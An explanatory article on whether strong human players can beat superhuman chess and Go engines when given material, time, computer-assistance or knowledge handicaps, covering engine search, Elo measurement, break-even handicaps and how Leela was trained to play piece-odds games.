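# Can people beat superhuman game engines when given a small advantage?

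## Superhuman game engines and the advantages a person can be given

An engine is a program that plays a board game. The strongest chess and Go engines are superhuman, meaning that they reliably beat the best people on equal terms. Chess engines reached this level in the decade after 1997, and Go engines in 2016 and 2017. The outcome of a game between a champion and a top engine is now uncertain only if the person gets an advantage, such as an extra piece, more time or a second computer to consult. Chess and Go players have long used handicaps to make games between stronger and weaker players competitive.

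In both chess and Go, two players take turns, both see the whole board, and luck plays no part. A chess player tries to trap the opposing king, and games between strong players often end in draws. Go players place stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround at the end, and that the player who moves second receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. The half point means the game cannot end in a draw.

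### How an engine chooses a move

Since the 1950s, game programs have combined two parts, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) calls the search function and the evaluation function. The search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation function scores how good a position is. An engine needs both. Without search, it would miss a capture three moves away. But search can almost never reach the end of the game, so the engine has to stop somewhere and evaluate the positions it has reached.

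For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, with weights for material, pawn structure, king safety and other features. Modern engines use a neural network instead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such engine, AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives each possible move a probability, which is in effect a first guess at which moves deserve attention. It also outputs a single number for the expected result, on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

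The search builds on these guesses. It grows a tree of positions, usually by one position at a time, and each such step is a visit, or playout. A playout starts from the position on the board, follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain, adds that position, and feeds the network's estimate of it into the averages of all the moves that led there. At every fork the engine needs a rule for which move to follow. KataGo, the Go engine that Wu wrote, follows the move with the highest value of

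V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here V is the average result found so far below the move, P is the probability that the network gave it, N is the number of playouts already spent on it, and T is the total spent on all the moves at that fork. Suppose that after 100 playouts move A has V = 0.20, P = 0.5 and N = 59, and move B has V = 0.10, P = 0.2 and N = 9. A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.32, so the next playout goes to B, although A has the higher average. If two more playouts do not change B's average, B's score drops to about 0.285 and the search returns to A. Most playouts go to promising moves, but neglected moves still get some. When the playouts run out, the engine normally plays the move that received the most.

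AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random settings and no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. It chose each move by search. After every game, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer to the distribution of visits the search had produced, and its estimate of the result was closer to the actual result. Search looks further ahead than the network does alone, so the network always had a somewhat stronger player to copy. As the network improved, so did the search, and the cycle repeated. On 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the time, after four hours. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the other 72. Wu later trained KataGo with far less computation. Its main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games on at most 28 graphics processors.

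The network therefore trains mostly on positions that arise in games between two equally strong copies of itself. A game that starts with a knight missing, or an opponent who plays in a way that no strong copy would, can lead to positions unlike those, so some developers train special networks for handicap play.

Most of the evidence comes from three engines. Stockfish is a free, volunteer-maintained chess program. It still uses an older search method, called alpha-beta, which examines huge numbers of positions and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Since 2020 it has used a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 is stronger than any human "even when running on older or low-end hardware", and that on the best hardware it searches over 500 million positions a second. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a volunteer project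 that set out to reproduce AlphaZero. It examines far fewer positions than Stockfish, uses a much larger network, and has played more than 2.5 billion games against itself. Stockfish's developers trained version 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored, so Stockfish also relies indirectly on self-play. KataGo is the strongest Go engine available to the public. Volunteers now supply the computing power for its training, and by September 2026 the project had moved to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

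### How people lost on equal terms

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost the first game of a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, studied its play for weaknesses, and won the match 4–2. IBM built a faster machine, improved its evaluation function and hired the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on it full-time. The new machine examined 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*, and it won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who followed the match, did not think this narrow win proved that a computer was better than the best people. Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position that he could have drawn, and he lost the last in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. In their view he had played the better chess over the six games but failed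 to take his chances. That judgement no longer held by 2006, when a program on a commercially available desktop computer beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. No major match on equal terms has followed.

Programs took longer to master Go, because it offers too many moves for plain calculation and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function by hand. They stayed around strong amateur level for years. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo won all five games against the European champion Fan Hui. Morris (2016), in *Google’s Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human*, noted that it was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. Earlier programs had needed extra stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. Experts had expected such a result to take another ten years. Hassabis (2026), who led DeepMind, writes in *From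 games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo learned first from games between human experts and then from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

### Four kinds of advantage

The most visible advantage is extra material at the start. In chess, the engine starts without a particular piece, which players call odds. At knight odds, for example, it has one knight fewer. In Go, the person gets handicap stones, which are on the board before the engine's first move. The Korea Times reported that Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo in July 2026 with two handicap stones. Organisers can also fine-tune the size of the advantage. Leela Chess Zero (2026) has offered titled players games at queen for knight, where the engine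 gives up its queen and the person a knight.

An advantage in time or computing power leaves the board as it is and changes how much thought goes into each move. The person can have more time, or the engine can have less time, a slower machine or a cap on its search visits. In the extreme case, the engine doesn't search and plays the move its network rates highest. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European professional, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website on the engine's weaknesses. That is far stronger than almost every amateur, but no longer superhuman.

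A person can also team up with a computer during the game. Chess players call such a team a centaur. Chess in which players may use any computer help is called freestyle chess, though some organisers now also use that name for a variant with shuffled starting positions. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-highest-rated player, played two games against Stockfish with advice from an older engine, Rybka. He drew one and lost one. He then played two games without Rybka but with the white pieces and an extra pawn, and again drew one and lost one. He did not win a game with either kind of help, but four games are too few to show that the two were equally useful.

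Knowledge gathered before the game is an advantage that requires no change to the rules, the clock or the equipment. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversarial policy, a program trained only to beat the Go engine KataGo, not to play Go well. One version lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,000 games it played against KataGo when KataGo didn't use search. A person who has learned such a pattern has an advantage over the engine even in a game with no handicap.

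Whether knowledge should count as help is debatable. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list several ways a contest between a person and a machine can be unequal, including knowledge, experience and computing power. They point out that between two people, a difference in knowledge is part of skill. Few people would say that Kasparov received a handicap in 1996 because he worked out Deep Blue's weaknesses during the match. The argument for treating knowledge separately when a person plays an engine is that the two sides are not equally able to respond. A person who loses to a trick will look out for it in the next game, while an engine with a fixed network will keep making the same mistake until its developers retrain it. A win that relies on such a trick also happens under normal rules, so it bears on whether the engine is superhuman, unlike a win at knight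 odds.

Real matches often combine these advantages. The Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress reported in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* that Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, beat Leela 4½–3½ at knight odds in January 2025. Benjamin had 60 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at once, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the result came from the knight and how much from the clock. Shin also had an advantage besides his two stones, because he had spent months studying KataGo.

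### What counts as a small advantage

A knight, two handicap stones and a tenfold cut in computing power have no common unit. A knight is usually valued at three pawns, but there is no way to convert pawns into points of territory in Go. A cut in computing power is a ratio, and its effect depends on the engine. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Counting positions doesn't help either, because AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and beat Stockfish, which examined 70 million. Comparing an engine's computing power with a person's is harder still. Canaan and colleagues consider measuring it by electrical power, total energy, storage capacity, the number of positions examined and money, and find difficulties with each.

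Whether a handicap is small depends on what it is compared with, even within one game. Shin's two stones were a small handicap as a measure of how far KataGo is ahead of the best person, since some analysts had thought he might need six. But they made the starting position very uneven. An AI evaluation put him 18.5 points ahead before the first move of the deciding game, with a 99 percent chance of winning. That lead would have been enormous against an opponent of his own strength.

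Each kind of help therefore needs its own scale. Material can be measured by the number of pieces or stones, read together with the engine's estimate of the starting position. Limits on computing power and time can be measured by the fraction the engine keeps. Half its usual visits is a mild restriction, and a thousandth is a severe one. A computer partner has to be compared with the opposing engine. An adviser much weaker than the opponent is modest help, but a person with an equally strong adviser could just relay its moves. Canaan and colleagues describe the absurd extreme, a "human" match in which the same algorithm chooses the moves for both sides. Knowledge is the hardest kind of help to measure. One possible measure is the time a person spends learning a flaw, but a flaw that takes an afternoon to learn may help more than months of general study.

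The break-even handicap can be a common target for the scales. It is the amount of help at which a given person and a given engine would each score 50 percent. It has to be specific to the person, the engine and the time control (the thinking time for the game). For example, a knight that is enough in a game of several hours may not be enough in one of three minutes.

We can then ask how much help a person needs to break even, and whether that amount grows over time. Engines keep improving, but that doesn't necessarily mean people need more help. Stockfish's developers put version 14, from 2021, at least 400 points above a top engine of 2016 in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their average score. Versions 18 and 19 each brought a further gain of up to about 45 points. These gains are against other engines from ordinary starting positions, and may not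 carry over to a game that the engine begins a knight down. People have also improved by learning from engines. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on Shin's match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult.

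## How the gap between people and engines is measured

Chess players usually express a difference in strength as a difference in Elo ratings. The system takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, and the international chess federation, FIDE, has used it since 1970. A single rating means nothing by itself. If a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the weaker player is D points behind, that player's expected score per game is

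E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a gap of 400 points, E is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the weaker player should score about nine points in a hundred games. For a gap of 800 points, E is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. The formula predicts only the total, so nine points could come from nine wins or eighteen draws.

Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that a player's rating changes after each game by K × (actual score − expected score), and that FIDE sets K at 10 for established top players and 40 for newcomers. A top player therefore gains 5 points for beating an equal and about 9 for beating an opponent rated 400 points higher.

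### Performance ratings

A performance rating is the rating at which a player's result in a single event would have been exactly as expected. Suppose a person rated 2500 plays ten games against an engine at knight odds, and the engine wins six, draws three and loses one. The engine scores 7½ points and the person 2½, a ratio of three to one. Solving the formula for D gives 400 × log₁₀(3), or 191 points, so the engine's performance rating is 2691. The calculation doesn't include the missing knight, so this figure means that the engine, without its knight, did as well as a 2691 player would have done with a full set of pieces.

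Ten games give only a rough performance rating. If the engine had lost one of the games it won, its rating would have been 2608. If it had won all ten, the formula would give no finite answer, and by convention FIDE counts a perfect score as 800 points above the opposition.

Performance ratings are especially sensitive to single games when the results are one-sided. In the forum thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who advises the Leela project, described a player who lost 25 rapid games to Leela at knight odds, drew two and won one. Kaufman estimated the player's FIDE rating at 2560, based on ratings of around 2750 to 2800 on Lichess, a free chess website with its own rating system. That estimate gives Leela a performance rating of just over 3000, but the figure would have been above 3130 if the player had lost the one game he won. Kaufman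 thought the result was probably lucky and called this kind of extrapolation speculative.

### Why 3600 and 2800 are on different scales

Only 13 people have ever had a FIDE rating of 2800 or more, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, while engines reach over 3600. Under the rating formula, a player rated 2800 would score about one point in a hundred games against an engine rated 3600. That estimate may be roughly right, but the ratings can't establish it.

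Engines get their ratings from games against other engines. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the predicted results of games between them. Only games between people and engines can show how engine ratings compare with human ratings, and the last major match on equal terms was in 2006. Comparing the two today therefore requires starting from old results and working up through a chain of increasingly strong engines.

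Such a chain relies on the assumption that expected scores depend only on rating differences, and that these differences add up. François Labelle gives a simple example. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, supposes that A beats B 80 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, and asks how often A beats C. The formula above, which uses a logistic curve, gives 94.1 percent. A normal distribution, which was apparently Elo's original choice and which FIDE still uses for its tables, gives 95.4 percent. The two curves nearly agree for small gaps and separate for large ones:

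| Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score, logistic curve | Weaker side's expected score, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

At a rating gap of 800 points, the choice of curve changes the prediction almost fourfold. It is hard to tell from real games which curve is right there, because players so far apart seldom play each other.

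Actual results also differ from the predictions at ordinary rating gaps. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, describes an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments in which the results did not follow FIDE's official table. FIDE compressed its rating scale in March 2024, after its own analysis. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, found in 4.1 million Lichess games that the lower-rated player scored more than predicted. A listed gap of 400 points behaved like a gap of about 340. Pav attributes this to ratings being noisy estimates of skill, so that part of any listed gap is measurement error.

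Berg compared about 2.1 million games between people with nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. Human underdogs did better than the formula predicts, while engine underdogs did worse. In Berg's model, a 3400 engine playing White against a 3200 engine performs as if it were 119 points stronger than its rating, and only about 39 of those points come from moving first. A 100-point rating gap therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing among engines as it does among people.

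Draws distort the engine scale further. Berg found that people with equal ratings draw between 35 and 55 percent of their games, while equal engines draw between 46 and 84 percent, and the strongest engines draw most often. An engine that draws 84 percent of its games against another engine and wins the rest scores 58 percent, which the formula converts to a lead of only 56 points. A large improvement in an engine's play can therefore raise its rating only slightly, because its opponents still make few enough mistakes to draw. People would make more mistakes, so the same improvement might matter more against them, or it might make no difference because the older engine already won every game.

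The time limits also differ. The engines in Berg's data had 15 minutes for every 40 moves, whereas a top player's main FIDE rating comes from games that last several hours. An engine rated 3600 is far ahead of other engines that were already superhuman, but its rating doesn't measure how often a world champion would draw with it.

### The break-even handicap

The break-even handicap avoids the long extrapolation because it comes from close games between the person and the engine. Close games are also more informative. A one-percentage-point difference in score corresponds to about 7 rating points near 50 percent, but about 120 between 98 and 99 percent.

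Elo measures how reliably the stronger side wins, while a handicap measures how large a disadvantage that side can overcome. A Go player who won every even game but could never win by more than half a point would have a rating lead with no upper limit. Yet a single handicap stone, which Labelle takes to be worth about 14 points, would reverse every result. In chess, an extra knight is enough to win with correct play, so a game at knight odds tests whether the person makes enough mistakes to lose that advantage. The Elo gap in normal chess is a poor guide to that. The break-even handicap also has a weakness that Elo lacks, because it depends on how well the engine plays from a bad position, which is a different skill from playing well from an equal one.

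Analysts often fix the handicap and look for the rating at which a person would score 50 percent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates this rating at about 2400 for rook odds and about 2600 for knight odds, when the person has 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. With 45 minutes instead of 90, the person needs a rating about 100 points higher. The estimate for rook odds comes mainly from 31 games in Jerusalem, where Leela scored 22 points against opponents with an average rating of 2166, a performance rating of 2321. Against the stronger half of the field, its performance rating was 2417. The estimate for knight odds is based on much less evidence, since the event included only two such games, and the result of one of them confirmed what the project already believed.

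A larger set of games comes from Lichess, where anyone can challenge LeelaPieceOdds, a version of Leela that starts with a choice of pieces missing. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen downloaded the games and sorted them by handicap, time control and the person's Lichess rating. The handicaps ranged from two knights to a queen and two rooks. Leela always moves quickly, so a longer time control helps only the person.

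Few of these groups contain enough players at exactly the break-even level. Gillen therefore used logistic regression, which fits one curve to the games of everyone who tried a given handicap:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bR))

P is the probability that the person wins, and R is the person's rating. A computer searches for the values of a and b that make the observed results most likely. The curve crosses 50 percent where R = −a/b, and Gillen took this midpoint as Leela's rating at that handicap. In an invented example where a = −12 and b = 0.006, the midpoint is 2000, a player rated 1800 wins 23 percent of the time, and a player rated 2200 wins 77 percent. If b is 0.00576, the curve has the same shape as the Elo formula.

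The method can use games from far above and far below the midpoint, but it becomes unreliable when all the games lie on one side. This happened at the smaller handicaps because too few strong players had tried them. The regression therefore extended the curve beyond the data, and Gillen thought the resulting ratings were inflated.

Gillen also guessed that all the estimates were a couple of hundred points too high because of who plays and how. People tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap once they start to win regularly, but those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a person. A reader commenting on the post added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. These effects all make Leela look stronger. One user played more than a thousand games at the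 largest handicap, which produced a visible spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499.

Practice also matters, and a newcomer's break-even handicap may be quite different a month later. Another reader, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first few games at queen odds, then worked out how to play against Leela and reached a score above 50 percent after about 70 games.

The Jerusalem event avoided several of these problems. It offered prize money for wins and draws, most participants used real boards, and players could not quit after a good result and leave the data weighted toward those who lost. But it had far fewer games, and most players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old. Young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, so the event may have understated Leela's strength, whereas the Lichess data overstate it.

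### How many rating points a piece is worth

*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) gives an approximate rate for converting material handicaps into rating points: roughly 70 Elo per point of material. It counts a knight as 3.0 points, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9.0, so at that rate a knight would be worth 210 Elo, a rook 322 and a queen 630.

The project's own figures don't fit this rate well. Moving from knight odds to rook odds adds 1.6 points of material, which should lower the break-even rating by 112, but the Jerusalem estimates imply a drop of 200. The announcement that contains the rate also mentions a gap of more than 400 Elo between queen odds and queen for knight. Those handicaps differ by one knight, so the rate predicts a gap of 210. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in networks and time controls, because the rate was meant for games of 15 minutes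 or less and the 400-point gap came from earlier bots with separate settings. But if the rate holds only for one network at one speed, it can't be used as a general conversion.

Labelle argues that the rate has to rise with playing strength, and fits this curve to the results of handicap matches:

Elo per pawn = 26.59 × e^(rating/1020)

By this formula, a pawn is worth 86 rating points at a rating of 1200, 189 at 2000 and 414 at 2800, doubling in value about every 700 points. This is probably because weak players make so many large mistakes that an extra pawn seldom decides the game, while strong players can turn a small advantage into a win. Labelle based the formula on a limited number of matches, some between people and some against computers, and describes it as a best effort.

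Evidence from Lichess games is more mixed. *How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate*, a post on the site, used 100 million games and found that simple advantages, such as an extra pawn, helped players of different strengths by surprisingly similar amounts, but the benefit of more complicated ones varied with strength. Having two minor pieces (bishops or knights) for a rook made a player rated 1000 to 1200 about 8 percent more likely to win, and a player above 2200 about 35 percent more likely. The players in these games won the material during play rather than starting with it, but the figures suggest that the effect of strength depends on the type of handicap.

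Pav used logistic regression to estimate how many rating points an extra piece is worth at different stages of the game, after adjusting for the players' ratings. Early in the game, an extra knight was worth about 100 points, a rook 175 and a queen 375. By about the fortieth move, the knight was worth more than 250. The early values are the most comparable to a handicap, though Pav warns that values at the very first move might differ. In chess with shuffled starting positions, an early extra knight was worth 175 points. Labelle's curve would put three pawns, nominally equal to a knight, at more than 800 points for a player rated 2400, so published estimates for the same material advantage differ by a factor of eight.

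The number of rating points a handicap is worth also depends on the time control. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 against strong grandmasters in games played mostly at three minutes plus two seconds per move, and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that people play about 600 points better at the slower speed when they receive rook odds, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 points in normal chess.

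Traditional Go ranks are defined by handicaps, so players one rank apart should have a roughly even game if the weaker one receives the handicap for one rank. The European Go Federation (EGF) built this into the rating system it introduced in 1998, in which each rank covers 100 points. Handicap stones reduce the effective gap by 100 × (H − 0.5) points, where H is the number of stones, so two stones offset 150 points. Unlike an Elo gap, a 100-point gap in this system implies different winning chances at different levels. A beginner at the bottom of the scale is expected to win 38 percent of games without a handicap against an opponent one rank higher, while a player at about the level of a new professional is expected to win only 19 percent. By the Elo formula, one rank is worth about 87 Elo points for the beginner and 250 for the stronger player.

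Labelle collected other estimates of what one stone is worth, ranging from about 50 Elo on one Go server to 302 for professionals. The AlphaGo team's estimate was 191. The American Go Association used a constant of about 270, which Labelle considers far too high for weak players. In both games, therefore, converting a break-even handicap into Elo adds an assumption and can obscure the actual results.

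### Perfect play and circular results

Elo ratings have no upper end, but there is a limit to how well chess or Go can be played. Neither game involves luck, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly, and no engine can force a better one. Most experts believe that chess is a draw from the starting position. If so, even a perfect player could not beat an opponent who avoided every losing mistake, and the rise in draws between top engines is what one would expect as they approach perfect play.

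When the komi in Go includes a half point, one colour must win under perfect play. A perfect player might therefore beat every human every time, which would make the Elo gap infinite and useless as a measure. Go players instead ask how many stones a perfect player, sometimes called the "Hand of God", could give to a top professional. Labelle reports that most estimates are three ranks. If that is right, the two stones with which Shin narrowly beat KataGo are most of the possible lead. But the estimate is largely tradition, and some analysts expected Shin to need six stones, so they clearly did not regard three as the limit.

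Labelle's curve for chess implies a ceiling of the same kind. Each additional pawn requires a larger gain in rating than the one before, so the total handicap approaches a limit, which is about 3.65 pawns for a player rated 2400, however strong the opponent. Leela appears to have passed this limit. The project values a rook at about four pawns and estimates that Leela breaks even at rook odds with a 2400 player in slow games. The most likely explanation is that the curve is wrong at the highest ratings, because Labelle fitted it mostly to human games and to engines that were not trained for handicaps.

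A perfect player who gives rook odds starts in a position where every move loses against perfect replies. Perfect play in the strict sense therefore gives no reason to prefer a move that sets difficult problems over one that loses at once. An engine that picks the moves people tend to answer badly could give a larger handicap than a perfect player that chose among losing moves at random. The largest handicap any player could give and still win depends on how often the person on the other side makes mistakes under pressure, so no player could win at rook odds against a person who never gave back a rook's worth of advantage.

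A single number also fails if strength is not transitive, as when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose the usual winner in each pair wins 75 percent of the games. From the first two results, the Elo formula would place A 382 points above C and predict that A wins 90 percent of their games, but A wins only 25 percent. If all three play each other equally often, their ratings end up the same, and the system wrongly predicts an even score in every pairing.

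Such cycles can arise when one player has a specific weakness that only some opponents know how to exploit. KataGo's weakness against the adversarial policy is an example. A chain of results linking people to the newest engine through older ones would not reveal such a weakness, which can show up only in games against opponents who look for it.

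## How engines learn to win from a losing start

Ordinary engines are poorly prepared to play from a piece down. When Stockfish or AlphaZero calculates, it looks for its own best move and then the opponent's best reply. This makes sense between equals, where a player who relies on the opponent's mistakes usually ends up worse off. In a lost position, it gives the engine no basis for choosing between moves, because they all lose against the best replies.

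An invented example shows the cost. An engine is a rook down against a person and has two candidate moves. Move A defends everything. The person has several good answers, and the engine can expect to score 10 percent from there. Move B sets a trap. One reply refutes it and cuts the engine's expected score to 2 percent, but any other reply throws away the person's lead and gives the engine 80 percent. An ordinary engine assumes the refutation, compares 10 with 2 and plays A. But suppose that the person finds the refutation only 70 percent of the time. Then B is worth

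0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 80% = 25.4%

That is two and a half times as much as A. B is the better choice if the person finds the refutation less than about 90 percent of the time.

In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, chess players argued over a real choice of this kind, between two moves that both lost against perfect play. One gave up a rook, and the other allowed a checkmate that even a grandmaster might miss. One contributor thought the second was clearly the better practical chance. Another objected that the losing side would still be in a desperate position if the opponent missed the mate. Both points matter, because a trap is only worth setting if the game is playable after the opponent falls into it. In the example above, the case for B depends on the 80 percent figure.

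An engine that is far behind also finds it harder to tell good moves from bad ones. Engines like AlphaGo maximise their chance of winning, and when that chance is close to zero, all moves look about equally bad. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, tackled this problem with a Go engine for a small board of 9 by 9 lines. Their network estimates how many points a player is ahead, a, and how certain that lead is, b. The chance of winning with x imaginary bonus points is then

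1 / (1 + e^(−b(a + x)))

Suppose b is 0.5 and two moves leave the engine 20 and 22 points behind. Its chances of winning are then 0.005 and 0.002 percent, and errors in the network's estimates could easily hide the difference. With 20 bonus points, the chances become 50 and 27 percent, and the better move is obvious. SAI can choose moves using these shifted estimates, and it recovered from severe disadvantages against weak opponents. But chess has no score to shift, and bonus points don't help the engine predict which moves a person is likely to miss.

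### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much extra material an amateur needs to beat an ordinary engine. The blogger's Lichess rapid rating was 1600, which an online calculator converted to roughly 1100 FIDE. The opponent was Stockfish 14 at Lichess's highest level, with one second per move.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games described | titotal's approximate win rate |
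|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10, with one loss | 90% |
| Two bishops | 4, with two wins and two losses | 50% |
| Rook | about 50, with one win and one draw | 2% |
| Knight | a few, all lost | 0% |

titotal's plan was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a player who receives queen odds starts with 39 points of material against 30, or 30 percent more. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 27 against 18, or 50 percent more, and the engine has fewer pieces left to create threats with.

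The gap between the results for the rook and the two bishops is surprising, because the usual values put these handicaps only one point apart. titotal attributes it to the rook being shut in a corner during the opening. The person therefore plays the early game with practically equal forces, and Stockfish had often won back most of the lead before the extra rook could take part. The usual values also understate the bishops. Leela Chess Zero counts a pair of bishops as 7.0 points and a rook as 4.6. With only four games, the true win rate at two-bishop odds could easily have been 20 or 80 percent.

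A person also needs some skill to use extra material. When titotal was a child, their father, a strong club player, won many of their games without his queen. Labelle's view is that material is worth more to stronger players, and an estimate by Kaufman, quoted by titotal, agrees with this. Kaufman put a knight at around 1,000 rating points for someone about as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old.

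Readers objected that the experiment was weak evidence of what a superhuman engine could do. The writer Gwern pointed out that Stockfish's developers neither train nor tune it for games that start with a queen missing. The person could play normal chess, while the engine was in positions it would never have reached on its own. Gwern therefore regarded the results as a lower limit on what an engine could achieve. Another reader replied that Stockfish has to evaluate many strange positions during its search, and do it well enough to avoid them. That is true, but recognising a bad position is easier than knowing how to fight back from it.

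Other readers focused on the engine's assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. One described endgames in which the person had a winning position but little idea how to win it. Stockfish's king would run away to delay checkmate for as many moves as possible, which made the win easy because the king no longer helped the defence. Strong human players behave differently. Readers mentioned the grandmaster Aman Hambleton, who is far weaker than Stockfish in normal chess but played for his opponents' mistakes. He gave up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game and still reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com by keeping the position complicated, refusing exchanges and relying on his opponents running short of time.

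Later engines largely confirmed the objections. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that its queen-odds bot performed at about 1800 in rapid games on Lichess. The Elo formula gives a player rated 1600 an expected score of about 24 percent against it, compared with titotal's 90 percent against Stockfish. This comparison is rough because the time controls may have differed. By the end of 2024, the project put the bot at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control. A reader rated about 2100 on Lichess beat Stockfish at rook odds on the first attempt. Against the Leela bot at queen odds, the same reader needed more than 50 games to win once with one minute plus one second a move, but was competitive with three minutes plus two seconds.

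titotal's main point was that a large enough material advantage can defeat a much stronger player, and these results don't refute it. But they show that the size of the advantage depends heavily on whether anyone has prepared the engine to play from behind.

### Contempt

The Leela project's first remedy was contempt, a setting that makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker than itself. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who works with engines, compares it in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the opening moves with the best winning chances.

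Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how the engine adapts its predictions to games between unequal players. For each position, Leela's network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. It learned these from games between equal copies of itself, so the program adjusts them with two settings. The first is a rating for how accurately the players play, and a lower rating makes draws less likely. The second is the rating difference between the players, which shifts the probabilities in favour of the stronger one. For knight odds, the project suggested an accuracy rating of 2700 and a difference of 250. By early 2024, its own bot used 3300 and 450.

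The adjustment helps because positions with the same expected score can offer very different chances against a weaker player. In one invented example, the engine can enter a simple endgame, where it wins 0 percent of the time, draws 20 and loses 80, or a complicated middlegame, where it wins 5, draws 10 and loses 85. Both have an expected score of 10 percent. Against a weaker opponent, the endgame figures might improve to 2, 28 and 70, for an expected score of 16 percent, while the middlegame figures might improve to 25, 15 and 60, for 32.5 percent. An engine that uses the adjusted figures will choose the middlegame.

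The effect on Leela's style was easy to see. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, analysed Leela's knight-odds games from around the time of its match with Navara, a Czech grandmaster, and found that creating and keeping tension mattered much more than playing the objectively best moves. Leela would often sacrifice one or two pawns on top of the missing knight and use its remaining pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces. It did exchange some pieces, often trading off an opponent's active piece to leave only passive ones.

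Contempt weakens an engine's play when the game starts level. Kaufman wrote in a 2023 forum thread, *LeelaKnightOdds*, that Leela with "gigantic Contempt" could not expect to hold its own against Stockfish from a roughly balanced position. Contempt also changes only how the engine values positions. The network's first guesses at each side's moves stay the same, and the search still finds clever replies that a weaker opponent would miss. The project recommended letting the search examine at least 10,000 positions for the setting to work as intended.

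The adjustment also depends on a network that can evaluate the position accurately, and Leela's standard networks had been trained on games that started with all the pieces. They still played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but poorly without bishops. They evaluated the position as if the missing bishops were still there and did not account for the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence. Stronger contempt did not fix this. The best settings for larger handicaps were close to those for knight odds, and the Leela Chess Zero project concluded that contempt helped mainly by producing a sensible opening without forced exchanges.

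### Odds networks and human-like opponents

The next step was to train networks on games with pieces missing. Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that this made Leela much stronger at knight odds. The developers started with a strong Leela network and generated games in which Leela played without a knight, and with its contempt setting on, against an engine that imitated strong human players. They then trained the network further on those games. The project soon had other odds networks for missing rooks, queens and combinations of pieces.

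Two contributors described the training procedure in December 2025 in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread that Kaufman started. The early networks needed about 100,000 games, and later ones needed 400,000 or more. Kaufman estimated that training from scratch would take millions. Kolby Mcgowan, who generates many of the games, explained that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns how to give odds with one colour and how people play with the other.

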